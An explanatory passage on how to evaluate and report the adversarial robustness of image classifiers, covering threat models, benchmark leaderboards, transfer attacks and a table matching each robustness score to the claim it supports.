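A report that someone has broken a defence also needs checking, because attacks can contain mistakes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), for example, disputes a published attack on one defence.

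The threat model should state what the attacker knows. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to submit queries, though the weights may remain secret. The same paper argues that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

Leaderboards make scores comparable by fixing the attacks and budgets. RobustBench relies on AutoAttack, which adjusts some of its settings during the search but can't adapt its design to an unusual defence. In 2025, *PRBench* added a public leaderboard for probabilistic robustness that also reports accuracy under attack, training time and the gap between training and test results. Its combined ranking weights every measure equally, so a user who cares mainly about clean accuracy might rank the models differently.

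A model that ranks higher on a robustness benchmark doesn't always have far fewer weaknesses. Olivier and Raj estimated how hard harmful perturbations are to find around each picture. For L-infinity attacks, they fixed most pixel changes at random and counted how many the attacker had to control to cause an error. They found that many benchmark gains came from removing the last few harmful perturbations around pictures that were already almost robust. Most of the defences broken by stronger attacks had not reduced the number of harmful perturbations at all.

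The number of pixel values an attacker must control is also a limited measure of robustness, because it changes only with the logarithm of the number of harmful perturbations that remain around a picture. If harmful perturbations were scattered evenly, removing 99% of them would raise the measure by only about seven, out of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

### What to report

A robustness report should state which changes the test allowed and whether the tester drew them at random, collected them or searched for them. If the tester searched for them, the report should also give the attack's settings and what the attacker knew. It should say who judged the labels of the changed inputs. If the tester simply kept the original labels, people should check at least a sample of the largest changes, where the label is most likely to be wrong.

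Transfer tests should name both the source and the receiving models, because the choice of model can change which attack looks best. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, two attacks called RAP and GRA used the same ResNet-50 as their source. RAP fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of pictures, slightly more than GRA's 84.6%, but on a vision transformer GRA reached 46.3% and RAP only 23.8%.

Each score supports a different claim, and the claim holds only under the conditions that the report gives.

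| Score | Claim it supports | Conditions to state |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy under random changes | How often the model is right if changes occur with the assumed frequencies | Range and frequency of each change |
| Accuracy on newly collected photographs | How often the model is right on pictures collected in the same way | Who took and selected them, and whether the model may have trained on them |
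| Probabilistic robustness | For how many pictures errors are rarer than a chosen tolerance | Tolerance, number of draws, and whether misclassified pictures count |
| Accuracy under a computed attack | An upper limit on accuracy against the worst allowed change | Norm, budget, attacks, number of steps and restarts, attacker's knowledge |
| Certified accuracy | A lower limit on worst-case accuracy for the tested pictures, if their labels stay the same | Norm, budget, and who checked the labels |
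| Transfer with any wrong label | How often perturbations from the source models fool this receiving model | Source models, budget, and treatment of earlier errors |
| Transfer with the same wrong label | How far the two models share a response to the perturbation | Number of classes, how the attacker chose the target, and the rate of agreement without an attack |
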